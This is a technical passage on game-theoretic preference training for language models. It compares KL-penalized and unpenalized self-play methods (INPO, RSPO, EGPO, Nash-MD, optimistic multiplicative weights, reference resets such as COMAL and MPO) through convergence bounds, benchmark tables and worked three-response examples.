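If a developer needs the penalty only to make training converge, bias is a side effect, and a method that converges without it is better. But a developer who distrusts the preference model uses the penalty to introduce that bias, and a method that finds the exact equilibrium of P̂ would remove the protection against the model's errors. The KL divergence protects crudely, though, because it penalizes every departure from μ, including departures toward responses that the preference model judges correctly.

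### What training runs show

The INPO paper tests the second job almost in isolation. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model for three rounds, with and without the pull toward μ, always keeping the pull toward π_t. In each round the model wrote eight responses per prompt, and either a Bradley–Terry reward model or a preference model picked the best and worst for training. GPT-4 models judged the results on three benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard scores are percentage win rates against a fixed model's answers, corrected for length on AlpacaEval, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

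| Judge used in training | Pull toward μ | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model | no | 35.4 | 33.6 | 8.10 |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | yes | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |
| Preference model | no | 41.6 | 36.5 | 8.31 |
| Preference model | yes | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |

The pull toward μ helped in all six comparisons, but the gains are small and reported without error bars. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and Arena-Hard has 500, so prompt sampling alone gives each win rate a standard error of roughly two points. Differences between models tested on the same prompts are usually more precise, but the six comparisons come from only two pairs of training runs. Replacing the reward model with the preference model made a larger difference on AlpacaEval, about five points with the penalty in place. These results date from 2024 and are now mainly of historical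 interest, since they concern one small model and judges that newer ones have replaced.

Tang and colleagues report larger gains in their 2026 paper on RSPO, which adds a penalty to the unpenalized method SPPO. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model of the same era, with PairRM, a preference model of only 0.4 billion parameters. The table shows results from the third round. Self-BLEU measures the overlap between responses to the same prompt, so a lower value means more varied responses.

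| Penalty | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 28.53 | 0.758 |
| Chi-square | 29.97 | 0.739 |
| Reverse KL | 34.21 | 0.691 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 35.44 | 0.714 |

The comparison favors the penalized runs, because Tang and colleagues tuned the type and strength of the penalty but ran their own copy of SPPO with its default settings. The gain was also smaller for other models, at about five points for an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model (38.77 to 43.66) and just over one point for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 (50.54 to 51.83).

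The timing of the gains fits the idea that the penalty limits drift. SPPO led the run with both KL penalties after one round, 24.79 to 23.16, and fell behind only later. When Tang and colleagues continued SPPO to nine rounds, its best model was still the one from round three. They suggest that over-optimization of PairRM was the cause. In support of this, a penalized LLaMA-3 model trained with PairRM performed about as well as an unpenalized one trained with an 8-billion-parameter preference model, which is expected if the penalty makes up for a weak preference model.

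Cycling could also produce a decline in later rounds, and benchmark scores alone are not enough to distinguish it from over-optimization. If the cause is over-optimization, PairRM should keep preferring later models to earlier ones while the outside judge does not. If the cause is cycling, PairRM should sometimes prefer an earlier model to a later one.

The theory predicts the effect on diversity, because π_τ gives positive probability to every response that μ does. The effect on length is harder to explain. Mistral's responses averaged 1,676 characters before training and became longer with every method. Tang and colleagues found that a stronger reverse KL penalty made them longer still, when it should have kept them closer to their original length. The penalty evidently had some effect in these runs besides keeping the model near its starting point, so the higher scores are only partial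 evidence against aiming for the true equilibrium.

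## Using a weaker penalty, a shrinking one or none

A developer who wants the true equilibrium π* can still use a method that converges to π_τ if τ is small enough that the bias doesn't matter, but a small τ slows training. Lowering τ during training recovers a little of the lost speed. Optimistic updates need no penalty, but their convergence speed depends on the game.

### One small penalty

Let ε be the exploitability that the developer will accept. Two errors contribute to it: the bias of π_τ, and the distance between π_τ and the final policy π_T. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, replacing π_τ with π_T changes an opponent's win rate by at most half of ‖π_T − π_τ‖₁. Together with Pinsker's inequality and the bound on the bias, this gives

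exploitability(π_T) ≤ τL + √(KL(π_τ, π_T)/2)

Here L = log(1/μ_min), where μ_min is the smallest nonzero probability the reference assigns to any response. For a uniform reference over n responses, L = log n.

A simple way to keep the total error within ε is to allow half for the penalty and half for incomplete training. The developer sets τ = ε/(2L) and trains until the divergence from π_τ is at most ε²/2. Zhou and colleagues use the same penalty for EGPO with a uniform reference and conclude that it reaches the target in about 1/ε iterations, up to logarithmic factors. This is because the two-step methods need about 1/τ iterations, and τ is proportional to ε. Plain mirror descent needs about 1/τ² iterations, which grows as 1/ε².

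Zhou and colleagues call Nash-MD's convergence to the true equilibrium unclear. Munos and colleagues bound only KL(π_τ, π_T), and the conversion that Zhou and colleagues use also requires a bound on KL(π_T, π_τ). The inequality above gets by with the first. Inserting the Nash-MD bound of 8/(τ²(T + 1)) shows that the exploitability after T steps is at most

τL + 2/(τ√T)

A smaller τ reduces the first term and increases the second. The best choice is τ² = 2/(L√T), which makes the two terms equal and their sum 2√(2L) T^(−1/4). Nash-MD therefore approaches the true equilibrium, but halving the guaranteed exploitability takes 16 times as many steps.

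The table shows how many steps the published theorems guarantee are enough for a game with three responses and a uniform reference. The penalty τ is 0.046 for ε = 0.1 and 0.0046 for ε = 0.01.

| Method | Steps for ε = 0.1 | Steps for ε = 0.01 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | 770,000 | 7.7 billion | 1/ε⁴ |
| Mirror descent | 2,600 | 480,000 | 1/ε² |
| EGPO | 830 | 15,000 | 1/ε |
| Nash Mirror Prox | 90 | 1,600 | 1/ε |

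Zhou and colleagues state EGPO's 1/ε rate with the step size as a separate quantity, which their theorem limits to about 1/(2n). With n = 1,000 responses and ε = 0.01, the guaranteed count is about 33 million for EGPO and about 11,000 for Nash Mirror Prox, where n affects the count only through L.

For a language model, L can be very large. If the least likely response that matters has a log-probability of −200 under the reference, reaching ε = 0.01 requires τ = 0.000025 and about 400,000 iterations of Nash Mirror Prox. A developer who worries only about opponents that submit the best of 1,000 samples from μ can replace L with log 1,000, which reduces the number of iterations to about 11,000.

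A small penalty requires even more computation when win rates are noisy estimates. EGPO's divergence from π_τ then has a floor proportional to σ²/τ, where σ² is the variance of the estimates. Keeping the floor's contribution to exploitability below ε/2 takes about 4L log(3n)/ε³ comparisons per response, for each of the two opponents in every iteration. With three responses and ε = 0.01, that is nearly 10 million. Since the number of iterations grows as 1/ε, the total number of comparisons grows as 1/ε⁴. Zhou and colleagues also bound the regularized game's duality gap directly. That bound has a floor that grows as σ²/τ² and leads to the same growth in total comparisons.

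### Lowering the penalty during training

Annealing starts with a strong penalty, under which training converges quickly, and then weakens it. Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, describe the regularized equilibrium as an attractor that moves toward the true equilibrium as the penalty falls.

In the simplest version of annealing, the developer trains to convergence at one τ, halves τ, and continues from the current policy. With a two-step method, each stage takes about twice as long as the one before, so the last stage takes about as long as all the earlier ones together. With plain mirror descent, each stage takes four times as long as the one before, and the last takes three quarters of the total time. Annealing therefore leaves the growth rates in the table unchanged.

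It does give the last stage a better starting point. The formula that compares two penalties with the same reference implies

KL(π_{τ/2}, π_τ) ≤ ½ [KL(π_{τ/2}, μ) − KL(π_τ, μ)]

so the equilibrium moves only a limited distance in all, however many times the developer halves τ. In the three-response game with μ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), halving τ from 0.02 to 0.01 moves the equilibrium by a KL divergence of about 0.0003, while the reference is 0.12 away. A stage that starts from the previous equilibrium thus begins more than 400 times closer to its target. But the error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration, so this saves only about 300 iterations of Nash Mirror Prox at τ = 0.01, and the earlier stages use up part of the saving. The more practical benefit is that the developer need not fix ε in advance and can stop after any stage.

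A staged schedule needs no new theorem because the EGPO guarantee holds for any starting policy. That guarantee therefore applies to each stage separately, provided that the stage runs long enough to meet its own bound.

Lowering τ continuously is riskier, because the pull toward the equilibrium weakens before the policy gets there. For small steps near a full-support equilibrium, the penalty multiplies the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy by about exp(−2S), where S is the sum of τ over time. If S stays finite, the cycling never dies out. For example, if τ starts at 0.01 in the three-response game and is halved after every lap of 30 time units, S never exceeds 0.6. The divergence then falls by only about 70%, however long training continues, and the policy keeps circling the equilibrium.

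If τ falls as c/t instead, S grows without limit. The exploitability due to cycling then shrinks as t^(−c), and the bias shrinks as 1/t. With c = 1 or more, the total falls as 1/t, the same rate as with a single small penalty. This calculation applies to policies near the equilibrium and is not a convergence theorem, but it shows how fast τ can fall while the cycling still dies out.

With plain mirror descent, the step size η also limits how far τ can fall. In the three-response game with η = 0.3, the policy spirals inward only while τ is above about 0.0065. If τ were annealed past that value without changing η, the policy would approach the equilibrium and then start to spiral outward. To avoid this, η has to shrink in proportion to τ, which makes the pull per step proportional to τ². The sum of these pulls grows without limit only if τ falls no faster than 1/√t, so the number of steps again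 grows as 1/ε².

Zhang and Stella object that every schedule adds settings to tune, and that tuning is harder when the payoffs change during training. They simulated rock-paper-scissors with payoffs that drift over windows of 1,250 or 2,500 iterations. A penalized learner of the kind used in current game-playing systems oscillated widely around the moving equilibrium, while an unpenalized alternative stayed close to it. Something similar could happen in preference training if developers update the preference model during the run, though they can also keep it fixed.

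### Optimistic updates

Plain self-play circles because each step responds to the policy it is leaving. Optimistic multiplicative weights, which Daskalakis and Panageas proposed in 2018, responds to a forecast of the next policy instead:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(η [2P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1})]) / Z_t

The quantity in square brackets is the response's current win rate plus the latest change in it. If the win rate has just fallen, the update uses a still lower value, as if the decline will continue. EGPO forecasts win rates by taking a trial step, which requires a second set of comparisons, whereas the optimistic update reuses the win rates from the previous step.

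This small change reverses the drift. In a cycle of three responses, let ω² be the product of the three margins divided by their sum, which is 0.0436 in the running example. In the linear approximation near the equilibrium, a small step of plain mirror descent multiplies the KL divergence by about 1 + η²ω², while an optimistic step multiplies it by about 1 − η²ω². At η = 0.3, one lap around the equilibrium increases the divergence by a factor of about 1.5 under mirror descent and reduces it by the same factor under the optimistic update.

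Larger steps speed up convergence. At η = 1.25, the divergence falls by about 7% per step, so reducing exploitability by another factor of ten takes about 60 more steps. With a penalty, each tenfold reduction multiplies the number of steps by at least ten.

However, the speed depends on the margins. If the margin of a over c were 0.004 instead of 0.3, the divergence would fall by only 0.12% per step at the same η. The guarantees for penalized methods hold for every game and do not depend on the margins. Cai and colleagues proved in 2024 that the last policy of optimistic multiplicative weights can converge arbitrarily slowly, even in zero-sum games with two actions per player.

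Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, give the first convergence guarantee for this update that is specific to preference games. They assume that some true equilibrium has full support and that η times the largest margin is below ½. Since no margin exceeds ½, any step size below 1 qualifies. They measure progress with the policy π̂_t, which starts at μ and accumulates the win rates without the forecast. After a burn-in phase of T steps,

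KL(π*, π̂_t) ≤ q exp(−c η² q³ C² (t − T))

where q is the smallest probability in π*, C measures how strongly win rates react when a policy moves away from the equilibria, and c depends on how close the step size is to its limit. If there are several equilibria, π* is the one with the smallest KL(π*, μ). A vanishing penalty selects the same one, so a developer who drops the penalty and starts training at μ loses nothing in this respect.

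### The burn-in phase

The linear rate begins only when the policy is already close to π*. Before that, progress can stall for a long time if the policy has almost stopped producing a response that wins more than half the time against the others. The others may be close to an equilibrium among themselves, so their probabilities hardly change until the rare response becomes common. Its probability grows exponentially, but from a tiny value. For example, a response with a log-probability of −20 that wins 55% of the time needs about 400 steps at η = 1 to become common.

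Chen and colleagues bound the length of this phase using a quantity that measures how fast such neglected responses grow. For ordinary step sizes, their bound grows as n²/(C⁴q⁶), while an earlier analysis by Wei and colleagues (2020) had a factor of n^(4/q). For ten equally likely responses, n²/q⁶ is 10⁸ and n^(4/q) is 10⁴⁰. The new bound is still far too large to be useful for text, because with full support q is at most 1/n, so n²/q⁶ is at least n⁸. Chen and colleagues say that neither this bound nor the later rate is tight.

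### When full support fails

Full support requires every response to tie with the equilibrium. This condition fails if there is a majority winner, a response that beats every other, because the only equilibrium then always produces that response. Bradley–Terry preferences with a single top score always have such a winner. The condition also fails if people clearly reject some response, such as a random string, whatever it is compared with.

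The assumption, which Chen and colleagues call natural, rarely holds in random games. A policy π that ties with every response must satisfy Aπ = 0, where A is the matrix of margins. With an even number of responses, a skew-symmetric matrix is usually invertible, so no policy satisfies this. With an odd number, the equation always has a nonzero solution, but it gives a policy only if its entries all have the same sign. If the margins are independent and symmetric around zero, this happens with probability 2^(1−n) for n responses, or about once in a thousand games when n = 11.

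The method can still converge when the condition fails. In a game with two responses, where the better one wins with probability p, each optimistic step adds η(p − ½) to that response's log-odds, so the policy converges to it. Plain self-play does the same. The theorem of Wei and colleagues covers any game with a unique equilibrium, whether or not that equilibrium has full support, though with the exponential constants. Neither theorem covers games with several equilibria, none of which has full support.

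Text seems to fall into this gap, since a good answer has many equally good wordings and some strings have no chance of being good answers. Exact rewordings don't cause a problem, though, because they behave like a single response here too. Wei and colleagues' theorem then applies if the game has a unique equilibrium after such responses are merged.

Rare responses are still hard to find without a penalty. After T optimistic steps in the two-response game, the log-odds of the better response have risen by ηT(p − ½). A long run with a penalty of τ = 1/(ηT) would allow the same rise, so a short unpenalized run has the same difficulty with rare responses. At η = 1, a response that 60% of people prefer and that μ produces once in a million attempts needs about 140 steps to reach a probability of one half.

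### Simulations without a penalty

Chen and colleagues compared the optimistic update with five other methods on two sets of random games. In the first set, each game had 10 responses, and the policy stored each probability separately. In the second, each game had 100 responses, and a small neural network turned random noise into a policy. All penalized methods used τ = 0.001 and a uniform reference. They chose step sizes with a grid search on 100 sampled games for each setting.

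When each probability was stored separately, the optimistic update's duality gap fell along a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, toward the plotting limit of 10⁻⁶. Penalized methods leveled off at a value that depended on τ. With the neural network, the optimistic update still had the smallest gaps. Three methods that solve an inner minimization problem in every round (SPPO, MPO and ONPO) did not converge, and took 3 to 10 times as long to run. Chen and colleagues suggest that the limit of 10 inner steps per round was too low for these methods.

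The optimistic update avoids only a small bias in these games. By the bound for a uniform reference, the best opponent of π_τ wins at most 50.23% of the time with 10 responses and 50.46% with 100. A difference this small matters for a numerical solver but would be undetectable in a comparison of two language models.

In the simulations, the learning rate selected for the smaller games corresponds to η = 3.6, well above the theorem's limit of 1, so the update works better in practice than its proof suggests. But the games favor the update. Chen and colleagues chose m random policies and built each game so that all of them are equilibria, which guarantees a full-support equilibrium whenever m is at least 1. In the smaller games, m ranged from 0 to 4. A game with m = 0 and an even number of responses almost never has a full-support equilibrium, so convergence there would be evidence that the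 full-support condition is unnecessary. Chen and colleagues lacked the computing resources to train a language model.

### Learning from single comparisons

The theorem for optimistic multiplicative weights assumes exact win rates. Without a penalty, nothing pulls the policy back after a noisy step, and Zhang and Stella note that optimistic methods perform worse when feedback is noisy. Two 2026 results deal with noise in other ways.

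Zhang and Stella return to the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, an older model from evolutionary game theory. In a preference game, with k(y) for the amount by which a response's win rate against the current policy exceeds ½, or zero if it does not, the policy changes as

d/dt π(y) = k(y) − π(y) Σ_{y'} k(y')

Responses that beat the current policy gain probability regardless of how common they are, and all responses lose probability in proportion to their share. Let Γ = ½ Σ_y k(y)². Because A is skew-symmetric, the cycling terms cancel and Γ falls at the rate 2Γ Σ_y k(y). It follows that the exploitability after time t is at most 1/t in every preference game, with no condition on the equilibrium.

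Zhang and Stella prove that with finite, shrinking steps, Γ falls as t^(−2/3), so exploitability falls as t^(−1/3). Noise adds a floor, because the update counts only apparent wins and a response that ties will appear to win about half the time. Their bound on this floor is weak. With three responses, guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.01 would take about 300 million comparisons per response in every step. The dynamics also give probability to responses that the policy never produces, which helps in a small game but cannot be done by sampling from a language model.

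Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, assumes much less information per step. In each round, both players draw one action, see both actions, and receive a single noisy payoff. Preference training fits this description, since a developer records both responses and asks one annotator to choose. With d actions per player, the current pair of policies has a duality gap of at most

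C √(d/t) [log(dt/δ)]^(3/2)

in every round t at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here C is a universal constant. No method can do better than √(d/t) in the worst case, apart from the logarithms. Earlier work with the same feedback had d² in place of √d. When players cannot see each other's actions, the published rates are slower, for example t^(−1/4).

To reach a gap of ε, this method needs about d/ε² comparisons, whereas the noise bound for EGPO implies a total that grows as 1/ε⁴. A small penalty is therefore not the most sample-efficient way to handle noise when the goal is the true equilibrium.

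Zhang's method works in phases, each of which halves the guaranteed gap. Within a phase, it updates a pair of auxiliary policies with a modified form of multiplicative weights. The players play a weighted average of these policies and the result of the previous phase, so the average that converges is also the current policy. When an auxiliary policy favors an action that the played policy rarely takes, estimates of its payoff become noisy, and the method gives that round less weight.

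This removes the difference between the average policy and the last one by storing the average explicitly as a list of d probabilities. For a language model, that brings back the problem that averaging parameters does not average output distributions. The constants are also large. With three actions and 95% confidence, the first phase alone lasts at least 8.6 million rounds and only halves the guaranteed gap from its largest possible value.

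## Moving the reference policy during training

A penalty of any strength causes no bias if the reference policy is already an equilibrium. No developer starts with such a policy, but the solution of the penalized game is always closer to the true equilibrium in KL divergence than the reference was. A developer can therefore keep τ fixed and move the reference instead, by repeatedly solving the game and making the solution the new reference.

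### Solve, reset, repeat

Let π^0 = μ, with superscripts counting rounds and subscripts still counting training steps. Each round solves the penalized game whose reference is the current policy:

π^{t+1}(y) = π^t(y) exp(P(y ≻ π^{t+1})/τ) / Z_t

This is the fixed-point equation for π_τ with π^t in place of μ. A reset makes π^{t+1} the reference for the next round.

Optimization theorists call this a proximal-point scheme. Rockafellar analyzed it in 1976 for monotone operators, a class that covers zero-sum games, and Nemirovski generalized the distance that the penalty measures in his conceptual prox-method of 2004. Perolat and colleagues brought resets to game-playing programs in 2021 and called the method regularized Nash dynamics. They subtract the penalty from the reward, train until the policy settles, and then make it the new reference. In 2022 they used the method to train DeepNash,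 which plays the board game Stratego. Adaptively perturbed mirror descent, by Abe and colleagues (2024), resets the reference after a fixed number of steps instead of waiting for the policy to settle.

Two groups then applied the idea to preference games at about the same time. Liu and colleagues' COMAL solves each penalized game by mirror descent, using INPO in practice. Wang and colleagues' Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) uses magnetic mirror descent and periodically moves the magnet.

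### Why every round gets closer

The earlier formula for the distance from π* to π_τ applies to every round, with π^t as the reference and π^{t+1} as the solution. Multiplied by τ and rearranged, it becomes

τ [KL(π*, π^t) − KL(π*, π^{t+1}) − KL(π^{t+1}, π^t)] = P(π* ≻ π^{t+1}) − ½ ≥ 0

Each round therefore reduces the KL divergence from π* by at least KL(π^{t+1}, π^t), the distance the policy moved. This bound is the central step in proving that the scheme converges.

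The reduction holds for every τ, and for every equilibrium if there are several. It still holds if the developer changes τ between rounds. If the policy gives every response positive probability, it stops moving only if it is an equilibrium.

The formula also holds for any other opponent π in place of π*. Adding up T rounds then gives a bound on the average policy π̄_T of those rounds:

P(π ≻ π̄_T) − ½ ≤ τ KL(π, μ)/T

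A single solve with penalty τ/T satisfies the same bound. With resets, the bound covers only the average over rounds, but a developer wants to release the last policy.

### The three-response game again

The table continues the example with μ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and τ = 0.1. The true equilibrium is about (0.364, 0.273, 0.364).

| Round | Policy | Best reply | Exploitability | KL(π*, π^t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
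| 0 (μ) | (0.200, 0.500, 0.300) | c | 0.14 | 0.122 |
| 1 | (0.275, 0.280, 0.445) | c | 0.029 | 0.021 |
| 2 | (0.359, 0.239, 0.402) | a | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| 3 | (0.380, 0.258, 0.362) | b | 0.007 | 0.0008 |

The policy still circles the equilibrium, as the changing best reply shows, but each round brings it much closer. Near a full-support equilibrium of a three-response cycle, a round multiplies the KL divergence by about

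1/(1 + ω²/τ²)

where ω² is again the product of the margins divided by their sum, 0.0436 here. At τ = 0.1 the factor is 0.19, so about three rounds reduce the exploitability by a factor of ten, whatever it was before. With a fixed reference, the same improvement takes a penalty ten times weaker and at least ten times as many steps.

A stronger penalty makes each round easier to solve but reduces the divergence less. At τ = 1, a round reduces it by only 4%. Weak preferences also reduce the progress per round. If the margin of a over c were 0.004 instead of 0.3, a round at τ = 0.1 would remove about 7% of the divergence. Optimistic updates would also slow down, but in this case the developer can compensate by choosing a smaller τ.

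Exploitability can rise at first, as in the earlier example with μ = (0.05, 0.20, 0.75). With τ = 0.3, it starts at 0.145 and is about 0.21, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.09 after the first four rounds, although the KL divergence from π* falls every round. A developer who monitored only the win rate of the best opponent might stop training after the second round.

### Two responses

With two responses, each round adds (p − ½)/τ to the log-odds of the better one, where p is the probability that it beats the other. So k rounds with penalty τ give the same policy as solving once with penalty τ/k.

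Suppose again that 60% of people prefer a response that μ gives 1% of the time. At τ = 0.1, the probability of that response rises to 2.7%, 7%, 17%, 36% and 60% over the first five rounds and reaches 99.6% after ten. A single solve at τ = 0.01 also gives 99.6%.

Whether resets save computation here depends on the method used to solve each round. Ten rounds at τ = 0.1 take about as much computation as one solve at τ = 0.01 with a two-step method, but about a tenth as much with plain mirror descent, whose step count grows as 1/τ².

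Moving the reference helps more when preferences contain cycles. In the three-response game with the first reference, one solve at τ = 0.033 leaves an exploitability of 0.013, while three rounds at τ = 0.1 leave 0.007.

### The convergence theorems

Liu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that if some true equilibrium has full support, π^t converges to a true equilibrium. The central step is to show that the total distance moved is finite, so successive policies become increasingly similar. Full support then keeps every probability above a positive bound. Without that bound, the policy could settle where a response with zero probability would beat it, because the update cannot raise a probability from zero.

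Wang and colleagues claim convergence without assuming full support. They argue that the divergence must fall by at least some fixed amount per round until the policy is near an equilibrium. But they take this minimum over a set that includes policies that give some responses zero probability, and for those policies the decrease can be zero. For example, suppose responses 1 and 2 tie, and a third beats response 2 in 90% of comparisons and response 1 in 40%. A policy that splits evenly between 1 and 2 does not change from round to round, although the third response beats it 65% of the time.

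The conclusion is nevertheless correct for any finite set of responses if μ gives each of them positive probability and each round is solved exactly. By a theorem of Tucker on skew-symmetric matrices, some equilibrium π* strictly beats every response that it leaves out, say by a margin of at least δ. Let q_t be the probability that π^t produces one of those responses. Since P(π* ≻ π^t) is at least ½ + δq_t, adding up the central step over all rounds gives

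q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + … ≤ τ KL(π*, μ)/δ

The probabilities of the omitted responses therefore go to zero, and their total effect on the remaining responses is finite. The responses that π* uses keep probabilities above a positive constant, so the full-support argument applies to them with a small correction, and π^t converges. No omitted response can beat the limiting policy. If one did, its log-probability would eventually rise by at least a fixed amount every round, and its probability would not go to zero.

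So the scheme does not need the full-support assumption, which is implausible for language models. But the limit does not show how fast the scheme converges, and with a vast number of responses, convergence may take too many rounds to be useful in practice.

Convergence also doesn't require a unique equilibrium, although Wang and colleagues assert that there is one. Their appendix proves uniqueness only for the penalized game, and their convergence theorem allows a set of equilibria. If at least one of these equilibria has full support, they all tie with every policy, so each round brings π^t closer to all of them by the same amount. π^t then converges to the equilibrium closest to μ, which is also the limit of the penalized game's equilibrium as the penalty goes to zero.

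Neither group establishes how fast the scheme converges in KL divergence. Liu and colleagues give a rate of about 1/ε² iterations for reaching exploitability ε in the 2026 version of their paper, but they derive it from a single solve with a penalty proportional to ε, without resets. An appendix to MPO shows that the duality gap shrinks as 1/√N after N rounds, even with approximate solutions, but the proof replaces the KL divergence with Euclidean distance, which corresponds to a different update from the one MPO uses.

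### Resetting too early

If the developer resets the reference to the current policy after every step of mirror descent, the penalty has no effect. Each step starts with the policy equal to its reference, so the penalty's gradient is zero and the step is the same as in plain self-play. Over repeated steps, the policy spirals outward.

A round thus has to be long enough for the pull toward the reference to take effect. Near the equilibrium of the three-response game, with τ = 0.1 and η = 0.3, resetting the reference every ten steps or fewer still moves the policy away from π*, while resetting it every 11 steps brings the policy slightly closer. A 50-step round multiplies the divergence by about 0.22, compared with 0.19 when the round is solved exactly.

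Liu and colleagues also prove convergence with inexact solutions, provided that the error in round t, measured by the KL divergence of the approximate solution from the exact one, stays within a bound that falls as 1/t⁴. Mirror descent's error shrinks geometrically, so it needs only a few more steps per round to meet this bound. But the constants in the bound are tiny. In the three-response game with μ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the error in the first round must be no more than about 10⁻²⁴, which takes mirror descent about 5,300 steps at the guaranteed rate for τ = 0.1.

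A simpler bound describes how errors accumulate. At an exact solution, the penalized payoff P(y ≻ π^{t+1}) − τ log(π^{t+1}(y)/π^t(y)) is the same for every response. If these payoffs differ by at most ε_t, so do their averages under π* and under π^{t+1}, and hence

KL(π*, π^{t+1}) ≤ KL(π*, π^t) − KL(π^{t+1}, π^t) + ε_t/τ

Errors therefore add up from round to round but do not multiply. They matter more as training goes on, because there is less divergence left to remove. In the table above, the third round reduces the divergence by 0.0034, so an ε_t of 0.00034 could cancel the whole improvement.

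In principle, a developer could also use the penalized payoffs to decide when to reset the reference policy. They would sample responses, estimate each one's win rate against the current policy, subtract the penalties and check whether the results are nearly equal. The check would miss responses that the model rarely produces.

The published methods use cruder rules. Wang and colleagues say it is hard to tell when a policy has reached the penalized equilibrium, so MPO resets the reference policy after a fixed number of iterations. Their theorem for this rule does not justify a finite number, because the proof lets the length of each round go to infinity. In 2024, Liu and colleagues reset the reference when progress under the old one had stalled. For the experiments in the 2026 version, they reset it every six iterations, or one pass through the training prompts.

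If the penalty τ grows too quickly from round to round, the reference also moves less each time and can stop well short of the equilibrium. When τ varies, the log-odds in the two-response game rise by (p − ½) times the sum of 1/τ over all rounds. If the developer doubles τ every round, starting from 0.1, that sum never exceeds 20, so any number of rounds moves the policy no further than a single solve at τ = 0.05.

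One of the 2026 training runs comes close to this pattern. To keep a model based on Llama-3 stable, Liu and colleagues raised the inverse step size from 0.002 in the first round to 0.1 in the next two. Since they held ητ at ⅓, τ rose from about 0.0007 to 0.033. If every round had been solved exactly, the last two together would have added only 4% to the first round's change in log-odds. Any benefit from those rounds therefore probably comes more from finishing incomplete training than from removing the bias of an exact solution.

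### MPO's frozen opponent

MPO's theorem assumes that each round finds the equilibrium of a penalized game, in which the opponent changes along with the policy. The practical algorithm of Wang and colleagues instead draws the opposing response from the reference policy and replaces the reference and the opponent together at the end of the round, so the opponent stays fixed at π^t within a round.

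Against a frozen opponent, the policy can only approach the penalized best reply:

π^{t+1}(y) = π^t(y) exp(P(y ≻ π^t)/τ) / Z_t

The win rates are now measured against π^t, the policy at the start of the round, so this is exactly one step of plain mirror descent with step size 1/τ. Ending the round early only shortens the step, because after any number of exact inner updates the policy is proportional to π^t(y) exp(s P(y ≻ π^t)), with s between 0 and 1/τ. Across rounds, the practical algorithm is therefore ordinary self-play, which drifts away from any full-support equilibrium.

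The difference is large in the three-response game, for example when training starts from μ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) with τ = 0.1 and each round reaches the best reply to the frozen opponent.

| Round | Policy with a frozen opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.041, 0.207, 0.752) | 0.14 |
| 2 | (0.101, 0.007, 0.892) | 0.26 |
| 3 | (0.677, 0.0001, 0.323) | 0.14 |
| 4 | (0.976, 0.0003, 0.023) | 0.38 |

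After four rounds, the policy almost always produces response *a*, and an opponent that always produces *b* beats it 88% of the time. Updating the opponent within each round reduces exploitability to 0.007 in three rounds.

Wang and colleagues use penalties of 0.2 and 0.3 in their main language-model experiments, which correspond to step sizes of at most 5 and 3.3. They train for only three or four rounds, which may be too few for a cycle to appear. If one response beats every other, plain mirror descent still converges to it, so freezing the opponent does not prevent convergence on such prompts. Good results from MPO are therefore compatible with the theory of self-play, but they are not evidence that the algorithm converges when preferences form a cycle.

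The remedy needs no extra memory, because training already stores the reference model to compute the penalty. The algorithm could sample both responses from the current policy instead of one from the reference. The inner loop would then be magnetic mirror descent on the penalized game, to which the convergence theorem for a fixed reference applies.

### What the original model no longer restrains

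Resetting the reference policy removes the bias because the regularization no longer permanently pulls the policy toward the original model. The reference still limits how far the policy moves in one round, but nothing limits the total distance it moves over many rounds.

Moving the reference policy weakens the protection against errors in the preference model. If the model wrongly gives a bad response a 90% win rate, each round at τ = 0.1 adds 4 to the response's log-odds. Its probability stays below one half after one round only if it was below about 1 in 56 under the initial reference policy μ, and after four rounds only if it was below about 1 in 9 million.

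The same growth helps good responses that the original model rarely gives. The limit on growth, a factor of about 22,000 at τ = 0.1, now applies to each round. A response that μ produces once in a trillion samples could reach about one in 2,000 after two rounds and become common after three. These figures are upper limits for exact updates. In practice, a response this rare would almost never appear in the training samples, so the model could learn to produce it only by generalizing from other responses.

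Even with resets, a response that μ gives zero probability never appears.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy might drift too far from the initial model and lose quality. They therefore also tested their models on mathematics, coding and general knowledge, where preference training can reduce performance.

A developer who wants part of the protection can stop after a few rounds, because adding resets has a similar effect to weakening the penalty. The developer can also keep a weak permanent penalty toward μ alongside the moving one. Nash Prox does this and therefore converges to the biased equilibrium π_τ.

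### Running averages instead of resets

The reference can also follow the policy continuously instead of jumping at intervals. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026), a preprint, uses a running average of the policy's past as the reference. For small matrix games, the method takes an optimistic step and then mixes the result with that average, giving the average a constant weight β. For neural networks, it averages parameters and applies a KL penalty toward the averaged model.

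Using a running average of the policy as the reference causes no permanent bias, because once the policy stops moving, the average catches up with it and the pull toward the reference vanishes. Savcı proves that every resting point at which all responses have positive probability is a Nash equilibrium, and that the method converges from starting points near such an equilibrium if the steps are small. Convergence from any starting point remains a conjecture.

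In the three-response game, continuously averaging the reference is nearly twice as fast as resetting it periodically. If the log-probabilities of the reference follow those of the policy at rate ρ, with ρ = τ = 0.1 and very small steps, linearizing near the equilibrium shows that the KL divergence from π* shrinks by a factor of e in about 5 units of time. With resets at the best possible interval, about every 19 units, the same reduction takes about 9 units. A fixed reference converges as fast as continuous averaging, but to the biased equilibrium. The advantage of averaging over resets depends on matching ρ to τ and on the strength of the cycle.

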